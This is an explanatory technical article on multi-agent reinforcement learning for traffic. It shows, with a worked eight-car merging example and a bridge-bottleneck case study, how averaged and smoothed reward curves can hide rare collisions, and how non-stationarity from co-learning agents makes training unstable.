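# Non-stationarity and averaged rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning: when averages hide collisions and other brief penalties

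## Returns, averages and moving targets in multi-agent training

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Researchers apply it to traffic, warehouse robots, electricity markets and games, and usually track progress by plotting average reward against training time. Suppose eight simulated cars learn this way to merge from a ramp onto a motorway. Their average reward rises and levels off at a fairly high value, but some of the cars still crash, and the curve may not reveal those crashes.

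Real experiments produce this combination. In *Z-Merge*, Ibork, Won and Das (2025) trained automated cars to merge on a simulated 320-metre stretch of road, where ordinary simulated drivers made up 40% of the traffic. On average, 93.25% of the vehicles from the ramp reached the main road without stopping or colliding, but 2.66% of the automated cars hit another vehicle. With a rival method that only adjusted the gaps between cars, crashes almost never happened (0.07%), but just 59.36% of ramp vehicles got through. The experimenters could report these figures because they counted collisions separately from reward.

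The vocabulary here follows *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026). An agent is a learner that acts in the environment, here the program driving one car. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. After every action, the environment gives the agent a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and the return is the sum of the rewards that one agent collects in one episode. That sum often discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. *Z-Merge* uses $\gamma = 0.995$ and steps of a tenth of a second, so a crash 20 seconds ahead weighs about 37% as much as a crash now. A reward curve plots average return against training time, usually averaged over agents and episodes and then smoothed.

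### One agent's return depends on every policy

With several agents in the environment, the next state and each agent's reward depend on what all of them do at once. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, write the expected return of agent $i$ accordingly, as a function of all $N$ policies:

$$J^i(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^N)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r^i(s_t,a_t^1,\dots,a_t^N)\right]$$

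Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t^j$ is the action of agent $j$, and the expectation runs over everything that could happen when these policies meet. The other agents enter twice. Their actions appear inside $r^i$, and they also help to decide which state comes next. From the seat of agent $i$, the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after its own action $a^i$ is

$$T^i_k(s'\mid s,a^i)=\sum_{a^{-i}}\pi^{-i}_k(a^{-i}\mid s)\;T(s'\mid s,a^i,a^{-i})$$

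where $-i$ means "everyone except $i$" and $k$ counts training updates. The physics $T$ carries no $k$. The other agents' policies do, so the world as agent $i$ experiences it changes whenever they learn. It follows that $J^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i}_k)$ and $J^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i}_{k+1})$ can differ although $\pi^i$ is the same in both.

A ramp car that always goes earns 1 if the car on the main road yields and −10 if it does not. When the other car yields 95% of the time, the ramp car's expected return is $0.95-0.5=0.45$. If the other car learns to yield 99% of the time, the ramp car's expected return nearly doubles to $0.99-0.1=0.89$, even though the ramp car still drives just as recklessly.

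The learners face the same ambiguity as the person reading the curve. *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) attributes biased estimates of an agent's objective to the difficulty of telling whether the agent's own actions or other agents' changing policies make its reward fluctuate.

### Two sources of change, and plain chance

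Non-stationarity is change over time in the rewards and transitions an agent faces. One source is co-learning, in which several agents update their policies at the same time. The other is change in outside conditions, such as growing traffic demand, a lane closure or a redefined reward. Arriving traffic is an exogenous input, a process that affects reward but that the agents do not control.

How hard co-learning bites depends on the training set-up.

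- Independent learners each update their own policy from their own experience and treat the other agents as part of the environment.
- Under a shared reward, every agent receives the same number at each step, whoever caused it.
- A centralised critic is a network that takes in all agents' observations and actions during training and estimates the return to expect, while each agent's policy still acts on its own observations.

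Independent learners face the full moving-target problem. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (Wang, Damani and colleagues, 2022) adds that the problem grows with the number of learners, and that stored experience goes stale because it was collected when the other agents behaved differently. A centralised critic helps because it takes the joint action as input, and given that action, the distribution of the next state doesn't change as the other agents learn. But as the formula for $J^i$ shows, the return still depends on what every agent does afterwards, and their policies keep changing.

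*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) described the problem in much the same terms, using repeated rock-paper-scissors as the example. If one player favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first adapts to that, and the cycle may never end. The survey already covered centralised critics, models of opponents and self-play, in which the other agents run the same learning policy or copies of it. In 2026 Maisonhaute and colleagues still list non-stationarity among the main difficulties of the field, and they describe the remedies as mitigating it. One remedy makes agents learn slowly while winning and fast while losing, which gives the others a steadier target. Giving each agent a separate reward does not remove the difficulty, because the other agents still influence the transitions.

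Randomness alone does not make an environment non-stationary. In *Z-Merge*, cars arrive on the ramp as a Poisson process (independent random arrivals) at a fixed rate of 900 an hour per lane. That is an average of 15 a minute, with a standard deviation of almost 4, so 11 cars in one minute and 19 in another would be unremarkable. The count varies, but its distribution stays the same. If the rate rose to 1,200 an hour during training, the arrivals would be non-stationary.

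The distinction is clear in theory but hard to recover from a stream of returns, as Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) found in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two agents on a task in which one names a target and the other moves to it. Halfway through training, after 20,000 episodes, they either reassigned the landmarks' colours or changed which landmark earned reward. Changing the reward rule visibly altered the learning curve, but reassigning the colours affected it only subtly, even though the agents' code for naming targets might no longer work.

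An automatic test did not detect the changes reliably. On raw returns, it caught each of the two kinds of change in only one run out of three, 18,424 episodes late for one kind and 4,178 for the other. On a moving average over eight episodes, it reacted within about a hundred episodes, but it had also raised some 300 alarms before the planted change. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva treat those as false alarms, but some probably reflect real change, since both agents were learning throughout. Smoothing probably accounts for many others. Neighbouring values of an eight-episode average share seven of their eight terms, so they tend to move together, and the test raises an alarm when ten recent values lie almost entirely to one side of earlier ones. A third detector, which looked for abrupt movement in the smoothed return, took around 250 episodes to react and raised about ten alarms before the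 change.

### What one point on the curve averages over

*Learning to Lead Themselves* (2025) writes out a typical plotted quantity: add up each agent's rewards over the episode, then take the mean over agents. A published curve generally stacks further averages on top. With $H$ time steps, $N$ agents, $M$ episodes, $S$ random seeds and a smoothing window of $W$ points, its height at point $k$ is

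$$C(k)=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=0}^{W-1}\frac{1}{S}\sum_{q=1}^{S}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{H} r^{i}_{t}(m,q,k-w)$$

With eight cars, 100 episodes per point, five seeds and a moving-average window of ten points, each plotted point averages 40,000 returns. Each episode lasts 30 seconds at ten steps a second, so those returns include 12 million rewards.

Summing rewards over time steps discards information about when events happened and how abruptly. A contribution of −10 may come from one crash or from a hundred steps of mild braking at −0.1 each. Some information is lost even earlier, when the designer combines different concerns into one reward. *Z-Merge* adds six components, covering concerns such as speed, safety, comfort and queues, after applying the tanh function to each one to keep any of them from dominating. A collision enters the safety component as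 −1, which becomes −0.76. By the published formula, a car 6 metres from a neighbour in its target lane gets −2, which becomes −0.96, a larger penalty for that step than the one for a collision.

Averaging returns over agents removes information about which agents were affected. Returns of 10 and 1 have the same mean as 5.5 and 5.5. Maisonhaute and colleagues discuss one fairness score that multiplies the agents' expected returns together, but it makes little sense when returns can be negative, as they easily can be where collisions carry penalties. When all agents share a reward, averaging over them loses nothing, because the shared reward has already removed the information about individual agents. The same review gives an example from MADDPG, a well-known algorithm with a centralised critic. In one test task, the released code first assigns a collision penalty to the agents that collided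 and then spreads it over the whole team. The original experimenters did report collisions per episode separately.

A team average can also hide how the agents work together. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, compared policies with nearly identical team return and found substantial differences in coordination, such as how often several agents chose the same task. Penalising those clashes directly changed the agents' behaviour but had little effect on the return.

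Averaging over episodes hides which episodes were bad and whether they had anything in common. For example, heavy traffic can lower the returns of all eight cars in the same episode. This shared drop still shows in the mean over agents, but the mean over episodes obscures it, because a few disastrous episodes can give the same number as isolated mishaps spread across many episodes. The eight-car calculation in the next section shows how much each averaging step shrinks a rare penalty.

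A random seed fixes the chance events of a training run, and researchers repeat training with several seeds to see how much chance affects the results. Averaging the runs hides much of this variation. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same single-agent algorithm 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. On one of them, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the runs failed. The mean curve followed a path that no individual run had taken, and the usual shaded band of one standard deviation did not include the failed runs. A standard-error band is even less suited to showing variation between runs, because it shows uncertainty about the mean and shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate, however widely they differ.

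Smoothing comes last and is often just a software default. *EPO* (2025), a paper on training language-model agents, smooths all its training curves with a ten-point running average. This spreads a one-point dip over ten points at a tenth of its depth, so a sudden failure looks like a slight decline.

### Objective, estimate and plot

People use "average reward" to mean several quantities that can differ in practice. One is the objective, which the learning algorithm is designed to increase. For agent $i$, this is usually $J^i$, an average over all the episodes that could occur. A crash counts in this average in proportion to its probability and its penalty. A designer who cares more about the worst cases can choose another objective, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average outcome in the worst fraction of cases, where the designer chooses the fraction.

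The plotted mean may not be what the agents are trained to maximize. Eight independent learners with separate rewards each try to maximize their own $J^i$, rather than the mean of the eight. That mean can fall while every algorithm works as designed, for instance when each car learns to push in ahead of the others. Designers sometimes build the mean into training. *CAMAR* (2025), a benchmark for routing many agents, examined a version in which the critic learned to predict a plain mean across agents. This "can blur important agent-specific differences", and learning became slow and unstable.

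Experimenters can't observe $J^i$ directly in a complex environment, so they estimate it from a finite sample of episodes, often reusing the training episodes to save computing time. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in the single-agent case, a larger sample of recent episodes gives a less noisy estimate but mixes the results of several past policies. It also cites earlier evidence that estimates from training data tend to be too high. Exploration can instead make them too low. The *Z-Merge* settings lower the exploration rate to a minimum of 1%. At ten decisions a second, this means roughly one random action per car every ten seconds, and some of these presumably come at bad moments.

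Plotting the returns involves further choices, including the smoothing window and the vertical axis. Untrained cars collect very low returns, which stretch the scale, so a later change that matters a great deal on the road may be smaller than the thickness of the plotted line.

To approximate the true curve, Echevarrieta and colleagues tested the policies from each run on the same 500 starting states, separately from training. This takes more care with several agents, because the expected return of one car's saved policy depends on the policies of the seven other cars, so the experimenter has to save those too.

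## A worked example: eight merging cars with correlated returns

The example in this section is a construction, with round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Eight learning cars merge in every episode, and car $i$ collects the return

$$R_i = 100 + F + e_i - C\,B_i$$

$F$ is the effect of that episode's traffic. It is the same for all eight cars, averages zero over many episodes and has a standard deviation of 10. The term $e_i$ is noise specific to one car, such as the size of the gap it met. It has mean zero and standard deviation 2. $B_i$ is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. A crash has probability $p$ and lowers the car's return by $C$. For now, each car crashes independently of the traffic and of the other cars.

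$F$ is the common factor, and $C\,B_i$ is the transient penalty. Most of the calculations use $p=0.001$, one crash per thousand car-episodes (a car-episode is one car in one episode). Trained agents have reached similar rates. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), the median of five agents, each driving alone on simulated race tracks, hit a wall about once in 1,000 episodes.

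The model leaves out the later rewards a car loses because a real crash usually ends the episode. It also leaves out the effect of traffic on crashes. Heavy traffic probably makes crashes more likely, which would make the cars' returns more strongly correlated than they are in the formula.

### The correlation between two cars

The terms are independent, so their variances add. A variable that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$, and multiplying it by $C$ multiplies the variance by $C^2$. One car's return therefore has variance

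$$\operatorname{Var}(R_i)=100+4+C^2p(1-p)$$

Two different cars have only $F$ in common, so their covariance is the variance of $F$, which is 100. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

$$\rho=\frac{100}{104+C^2p(1-p)}$$

This is the share of a car's variance that comes from traffic. The structure is a one-way random-effects model, and *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient* defines the intraclass correlation as the same ratio, shared variance over total variance. That model assumes normally distributed terms. Crash penalties are far from normal, but the derivation above requires only variances and independence.

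If no car ever crashes, the correlation is $100/104$, or 0.962. The table shows what crashes do to it.

| Crash probability $p$ | Correlation at $C=10$ | Correlation at $C=50$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| 0.001 | 0.961 | 0.939 |
| 0.01 | 0.952 | 0.777 |

Correlation is a weak but usable signal of crashes. With the small penalty, ten times as many crashes lower the correlation by less than 0.01. Estimating it for one pair of cars from 100 episodes gives a standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) of about 0.008, roughly as large as the change. With the large penalty, the same increase in crashes lowers the correlation from 0.94 to 0.78, which is hard to miss.

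Even the large drop doesn't appear in every sample. At $p=0.01$, two given cars both get through 100 episodes without a crash about 13% of the time ($0.99^{200}$), and in those samples the estimated correlation stays near 0.96. The correlation can also drop for a harmless reason. If nobody crashes but traffic becomes more regular, so that the standard deviation of $F$ halves to 5, the correlation falls to $25/29=0.862$, the same value that a crash rate of about 0.5% would produce at $C=50$ under the original traffic.

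Most collisions between vehicles involve at least two of them, which changes the covariance. Let at most one collision happen per episode, always between two of the eight learning cars, with every pair equally likely. To keep each car's crash probability at $p$, the collision must have probability $4p$. There are 28 pairs, so any given pair collides with probability $4p/28=p/7$, and the correlation becomes

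$$\rho=\frac{100+C^2(p/7-p^2)}{104+C^2p(1-p)}$$

At $C=50$ and $p=0.01$, the correlation is 0.803 instead of 0.777. It still falls as crashes become more common, but by slightly less. If the same two cars always collide with each other, however, perhaps because they meet at the same point of the ramp, their correlation rises to 0.969, above the crash-free value. A high correlation between two cars' returns is therefore not evidence that they drive safely.

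### When the reward itself is shared

The correlation also depends on which cars the designer penalises for a crash. In *Z-Merge*, Ibork and colleagues penalise a car for its own collisions, as the formula for $R_i$ does. A designer could instead subtract $C$ from the return of all eight cars whenever any of them crashes. The penalty then becomes part of the common factor, so crashes raise the correlation instead of lowering it as they do under individual penalties. At $C=50$ and $p=0.01$, it rises from 0.962 to 0.987.

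With a fully shared reward, the correlation is 1 by construction, however many cars crash. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) trains merging cars on a sum of this type, which combines the individual terms with global ones, including a penalty proportional to the total number of collisions. Eight return curves then give no more information than one. The same holds in medical surveys. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that measuring more than one subject in a cluster brings no advantage when all the subjects in it are identical.

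*Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues, 2021) uses an in-between design, giving each car the average reward of itself and its neighbours. Neighbouring cars' returns then overlap even when traffic has no effect, so a correlation from that paper's simulator would not measure the same thing as one from *Z-Merge*.

### Averaging over the fleet

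Now average the returns of $N$ cars within one episode. The individual terms partly cancel, but $F$ is the same in every return and passes through unchanged:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar R)=100+\frac{4+C^2p(1-p)}{N}$$

For eight cars with $C=50$ and $p=0.001$, the variance of the average return is $100+6.5/8$, or about 100.8. A single car's return has a variance of 106.5, so averaging over eight cars removes about 5% of it. Even eight thousand cars would not bring the variance below 100, because averaging reduces the variance from differences between cars, including crashes, but not the variance from the traffic noise they share.

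Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign treatments to whole clinics rather than to individual patients. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives the usual correction, which multiplies the variance by $1+(n-1)\rho$ for groups of $n$. With eight cars and a correlation of 0.939, the multiplier is 7.6, so the eight cars provide as much information about mean return as 1.06 independent cars would. An experimenter who treats 800 returns from 100 episodes as independent gets a standard error of 0.37 instead of the correct 1.00.

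The mistake is fairly common outside traffic simulation. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) computed both kinds of standard error for a reading-comprehension test of language models in which several questions refer to the same passage. Accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

A single crash at $C=50$ lowers one car's return by 50, nearly five times that return's usual standard deviation. It lowers the fleet average for that episode by only $50/8=6.25$. Since traffic alone moves the fleet average by 10 in a typical episode, nobody would pick out the crash from that one value. The crash lowers a 250-episode rolling mean by $6.25/250=0.025$, while ordinary variation between episodes gives that mean a standard deviation of about 0.63.

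A car that crashes once in a thousand episodes loses 0.05 of expected return, and one that crashes once in a hundred loses 0.5. This tenfold rise in the crash rate lowers the smoothed curve by only 0.45, which is within its normal fluctuation. Over 250 episodes, it raises the number of crashes in the fleet from about two to about 20.

An experimenter who has kept the individual returns can instead remove the effect of traffic by subtracting from each car's return the mean of the other seven in the same episode. This cancels $F$ and leaves a difference with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4+4/7}=2.1$ when nobody crashes. A crash at $C=50$ then stands out by 23 standard deviations, and one at $C=10$ by almost five. This method requires individual rewards and would miss a pile-up involving all eight cars.

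### Three ways to detect one crash in a thousand

Suppose an experimenter has two saved policies. Cars never crash under the first and crash with $p=0.001$ under the second. Everything else is the same, and $C=50$. How many episodes does it take to tell the policies apart?

The most common method is to compare average returns. The expected difference is $Cp=0.05$. With $n$ independent episodes per policy, the two variances add, and the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(100.81+100.50)/n}$. Setting twice this error equal to 0.05 gives

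$$n=\frac{4\times201.31}{0.05^2}\approx 322{,}000$$

episodes for each policy. Chen and colleagues trained their merging cars for about 20,000 episodes altogether. During those 322,000 episodes, cars under the riskier policy would crash nearly 2,600 times.

Matched traffic does far better. If both policies face the same arrivals, $F$ cancels in each episode's difference, and only the individual terms and the crashes remain. Their variance is $(4+2.50)/8+4/8=1.31$, so

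$$n=\frac{4\times1.31}{0.05^2}\approx 2{,}100$$

The experimenter can also ignore returns and look for a crash. In $n$ episodes, eight cars have $8n$ chances to crash, and the probability that none does is $0.999^{8n}$. This probability falls to 5% when $8n$ reaches 2,995, which takes 375 episodes. The same result follows from the rule of three, which says that if an event does not occur in $m$ trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is $3/m$. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials and warns against reading zero events as zero risk. Here, 375 episodes without a crash would be consistent with any crash rate up to about one in a thousand per car per episode.

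This comparison favors the averages. When the true difference is exactly two standard errors, the observed difference exceeds two standard errors only about half the time, whereas the crash count above has a 95% chance of success. Miller's sample-size formula corrects for this by replacing the factor $2^2$ with $(1.96+1.64)^2$, about 13, which gives the averages a 95% chance of detection too, with a 5% rate of false alarms.

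| Method | Episodes per policy for a 50% chance | For a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Average returns, separate traffic | 322,000 | 1,046,000 |
| Average returns, matched traffic | 2,100 | 6,800 |
| At least one crash | 87 | 375 |

All of these figures assume that policies are frozen, episodes are independent, crashes are independent between cars, and the simulator records every crash. If collisions always involve two learning cars, as in the variant above, the same number of crashed cars comes from half as many episodes, and it takes about 750 episodes to see at least one crash.

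Crash counting also benefits greatly from setting $p=0$ for the safer policy, because a single crash is then enough to tell the policies apart. Telling $p=0.001$ from $p=0.002$ is harder. By the two-standard-error rule, it takes about 1,500 episodes per policy with crash counts, 3,100 with average returns on matched traffic and 323,000 with average returns on separate traffic. Counting needs about half as many episodes as the matched comparison, so most of its advantage over the ordinary reward curve comes from removing the variation in returns caused by traffic.

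Matching works better the more similarly the two policies respond to the same traffic. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that running two systems on the same $n$ random seeds reduces the variance of the estimated difference by $\frac{2}{n}$ times the covariance of their outcomes. If both outcomes vary equally and have correlation $r$, one matched run gives as much precision as $1/(1-r)$ unmatched ones. For the eight cars, $r$ is 0.993, so the gain is about 150-fold. If the riskier policy coped differently with heavy traffic and $r$ fell to 0.9, the gain would shrink to tenfold, and the experimenter would need about 32,000 episodes.

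Sharma's own test was an economic simulation with 100 households, in which a government learned tax policies with and without a basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, and most exceeded 0.9. In one comparison, matching made the confidence interval for income per head ten times narrower. But the gain isn't guaranteed, and a negative correlation would make matching worse than independent runs. In a traffic simulator, a shared seed may not even produce the same traffic. If arrivals and driver behaviour draw from a single stream of random numbers, one extra lane change can shift every later draw. Recording the arrivals avoids this problem. (Learning algorithms can remove some of the same noise during training with an input-dependent baseline, which predicts the return from the actual arrivals.)

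Routine checks during training are much smaller than any of these samples. Chen and colleagues tested their policies on three episodes after every 200 episodes of training. With the example's eight cars and $p=0.001$, a three-episode check would include a crash 2.4% of the time.

Counting crashes also takes more episodes as they become rarer. Besides the driving agents, Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stay on its feet, and the median agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more than the agent's entire training. They therefore trained a second network to predict failures, using the many falls of earlier, weaker versions of the agent, and tested the final agent from the starting positions that the network rated most dangerous. With this method, the median number of episodes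 needed to find a fall dropped to 33. The method relies on the final agent failing in roughly the same ways as the earlier ones.

### Doesn't the expected return already include every crash?

A defender of reward curves has a good reply to all this. Expectation is linear, so the expected return of each car, and of the fleet, is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}[R_i]=100-Cp$$

Neither correlation nor the number of cars appears in it. Every crash incurs the full penalty the designer set. If 0.05 is too small to notice, the designer has given such crashes too little weight, and the remedy is a larger $C$.

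The first half of this is right. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) notes that the mean of sampled returns is an unbiased estimator of the expected return, and the example doesn't contradict that. With enough episodes from fixed policies, the average does reveal the crashes. But unbiased estimates can still be very noisy. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. A car that crashes slightly more often than once in 100 million miles then has a negative expected return, yet nearly every test drive of practical length would end with an excellent average.

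Raising $C$ helps, up to a point. The table repeats the two-standard-error calculation for $p=0.001$ against $p=0$.

| Penalty $C$ | Episodes per policy, separate traffic | Matched traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,040,000 | 40,500 |
| 50 | 322,000 | 2,100 |
| 200 | 20,600 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 1,300 | 500 |

However large $C$ becomes, neither column falls below about 500. A larger penalty widens the gap between the policies, but it also adds variance, because the average now depends heavily on whether the sample happened to contain two crashes or six. In the limit $C$ cancels out of the formula, which leaves $n\approx 1/(2p)$, enough episodes for four expected crashes. By then the average return is just a roundabout way of counting crashes. (With so few crashes the normal approximation is rough, so the bottom row gives orders of magnitude.)

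Smoothing cancels part of the gain. At $C=1000$, one crash lowers the fleet average by 125 for one episode, which is easy to see on the raw curve. The same crash lowers the 250-episode rolling mean by 0.5, less than one standard deviation.

The learning algorithm also has to work from finite samples. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) makes this point about the policy gradient, the estimated direction in which a learner should change its policy to get more reward. Most driving situations are uneventful and contribute little safety information to that estimate. The few dangerous ones contribute nearly all of it, so the estimate varies widely between batches of data. Even if the objective includes a penalty, most training batches may contain no examples of it.

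A second problem, which averaging over more episodes cannot fix, is that a gain in speed can offset the penalty for crashes. Suppose the cars learn to drive faster, which adds 0.5 to each car's return but raises its crash probability from 0 to 0.01. At $C=50$, the added crash risk lowers each car's expected return by 0.5, so it stays at 100. The fleet of eight goes from no crashes to about eight in every hundred episodes, but even a perfect measurement of average return would not show the change. The same happens at any $C$ whenever the gain from speed equals $C$ times the rise in crash probability.

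Published reward functions have allowed worse bargains than this. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked, under nine reward functions from research on autonomous driving. Seven of them gave the crashing car the higher return. For each function, the team also worked out how many kilometres per collision would make driving exactly as good as staying parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. (One came from work on a racing game, where real-world safety standards hardly apply.)

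A defender can again answer that these designers set $C$ too low. That is fair, but Knox and colleagues note that if the penalty is very large, a car that still drives badly may learn that the best policy is not to move. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) raises a more basic objection to relying on $C$. A penalty weight sets the trade-off between the task and the requirement, but not the level that the requirement must reach. Someone who wants at most one crash in 10,000 car-episodes can't calculate the right $C$ from that limit, and has to guess a value, train, count the crashes and try again.

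Sometimes no penalty weight works. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimizing $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some limit between 0 and 1. The best permitted answer puts $\sin x$ exactly at the limit. If a penalty of $c\sin x$ replaces the limit, any $c$ below 1 puts the minimum at $x=\pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and any $c$ above 1 puts it at $x=0$, where $\cos x$ is larger than the limit requires. On the ramp, one penalty could similarly leave too many crashes and a slightly larger one could leave the cars standing still, with no penalty giving a result in between. Ramirez and colleagues would state the permitted level of crashes as a constraint and let the training procedure adjust the weight until the policy meets it, which requires measuring crashes separately from the rest of the return.

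## A bridge bottleneck: one shared reward and unstable curves

After the toll plaza of the San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge, 15 lanes narrow to eight and then to five. In *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020) simulated a smaller version, in which four lanes narrow to two and then to one. They trained some of the cars to get more traffic through. These learning cars made up 5, 10, 20 or 40% of the traffic, which came to between 20 and 200 cars. A learning car that stopped before the lanes narrowed also held back the simulated human drivers behind it, so the learning cars acted as moving traffic lights. The experimenters switched off lane changing so that nobody could drive around a waiting car.

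All the learning cars shared one policy. The training algorithm, TD3, uses a buffer of stored experience to estimate the return of each action, and shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. TD3 is a single-agent algorithm, but Vinitsky and colleagues used it to train the cars as independent learners. The cars therefore learned partly from stale data, recorded when the other cars were following older versions of the policy.

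The reward at step $t$ was

$$r_t=\frac{n_t}{50}$$

where $n_t$ is the number of vehicles of any kind that left the network in that step. A step lasted 2.5 seconds and an episode 400 steps, after a 300-second warm-up without control. Every learning car in the network received the same reward at each step. Two cars that are present throughout an episode therefore have identical returns, even if one of them held traffic back at the right moment and the other blocked an empty road for no reason. Their agreement says nothing about which car helped. A car's decision to enter the bottleneck also takes 20 steps or more to affect the reward, and by then many other cars have acted. The reward has no term for collisions.

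### How a jam forms and persists

Capacity drop is a sudden fall in the flow through a bottleneck when too many vehicles arrive. Up to a critical inflow, vehicles leave as fast as they arrive. Above it, a jam forms and fewer vehicles get through than before. Vinitsky and colleagues measured this without any learning cars, at inflows from 400 to 3,500 vehicles an hour, with 20 runs at each. Congestion did not form below 2,300 vehicles an hour and almost always formed above 2,500. When the uncontrolled bottleneck was congested, about 1,550 vehicles an hour got through.

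These figures also show why a jam lasts. When 2,400 vehicles arrive and 1,550 leave each hour, the queue grows by 850 an hour, or about 14 a minute. On an empty road, 2,200 vehicles an hour would flow freely, but cutting the inflow to 2,200 doesn't clear a jam because more vehicles still arrive than leave. The queue shrinks only while the inflow is below 1,550, and a long queue takes a long time to empty. One learning car that waits makes almost no difference, so the learners rarely get evidence that a jam can be cleared.

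Training used an average inflow of 2,400 vehicles an hour, between the two thresholds, with a random number of vehicles entering at each step. The study does not examine how this randomness affected the returns, but small differences in arrivals might have had large effects. If the arrivals were Poisson, the warm-up would bring 200 vehicles on average, with a standard deviation of 14, or about 170 an hour. Two episodes with identical settings could easily start with rates of 2,230 and 2,570 an hour. The thresholds describe average inflows over whole runs, so these figures don't determine which episode jams. Still, a chance cluster of cars could plausibly start a lasting jam in one episode but not the other.

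If traffic flowed freely for the full 1,000 seconds, about 667 vehicles would leave, for a return of 13.3. If it were jammed throughout, about 431 would leave, for a return of 8.6. Cars that drove the same way could therefore receive returns that differ by more than a third. Training for throughput may increase this sensitivity. According to *Optimizing Traffic in Virtual and Real Space*, a study of freeway control, maximizing traffic volume usually brings traffic closer to the point where flow becomes unstable.

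### Stable curves at 10%, oscillation at 40%

Vinitsky and colleagues trained 35 random seeds at each of two proportions of learning cars and published reward curves for nine of the 35. They also explained what the heights of the curves mean. Multiplying a return by 50 gives the number of vehicles that left, and hence an approximate hourly flow.

| Average return | Behaviour | Approximate outflow per hour |
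|---|---|---|
| Around 10 | A high-scoring policy | 1,800 |
| Slightly above 8 | All cars drive straight in without pausing | 1,500 |
| Below 2 | Most cars come to a full stop | Under 360 |

The conversion assumes that each learning car stays for the whole episode. This is roughly true during training, because the simulator sent cars that reached the exit back to the start.

At a 10% share, training was fairly stable, and most seeds converged quickly to a good policy. At 40%, the curves oscillated rapidly. A value of 6 on such a curve could mean either that cars hesitate too long in every episode or that good episodes scoring 10 are mixed with standstills scoring 2.

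The final throughput looks much better than the training curves. With the fullest set of observations and an inflow of 3,500 vehicles an hour, the selected controllers let out 1,817 an hour at a 5% share, 1,888 at 10%, 1,980 at 20% and 2,034 at 40%. The 40% share had the worst training curves but the highest throughput, almost a third above the 1,550 reached without control. At an inflow of 2,400, the 40% controller also matched a traffic light that regulated entry to the bottleneck.

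### Is co-learning to blame?

Vinitsky and colleagues attribute the oscillation to independent learners learning at the same time. They reject variation in outflow as the cause because its standard deviation was low. For the 40% controller above, they report a standard deviation of 45 vehicles an hour, or only 0.25 on the scale of returns.

Two other facts suggest that random arrivals were not the main cause. Arrivals were just as random at the 10% share, where the curves were stable. And if luck had often decided whether a jam formed, cars that drove straight in would sometimes have scored about 13, and their average would have been well above 8. Perhaps the cars sent back to the start added to the inflow and made a jam almost certain. But the spread of 45 comes from a finished controller chosen because it performed well, and a half-trained policy that keeps traffic near the threshold may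 be much more sensitive to a few extra cars.

TD3 itself may also contribute to the instability. It modifies an older algorithm, DDPG, which *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling* (2025) calls "notoriously unstable" in single-agent experiments. TD3 was meant to be more stable, and it worked at the 10% share, but raising the share to 40% changes more than the number of moving targets.

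The buffer held 100,000 samples. If a sample is one car's experience of one step, 200 learning cars fill the buffer in 1.25 episodes, whereas 20 cars need 12.5. With 200 cars, one jammed episode could overwrite most of the earlier experience, so the policy would learn almost entirely from the jam. The next few updates might then overcorrect. This would also make the curve oscillate, but the cause would be losing old samples too quickly rather than keeping outdated ones.

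Differences in tuning may also contribute, because the team chose the training settings separately for each share. The published learning rates and replay settings are the same at 10% and 40% for only one of the three observation sets the team tested.

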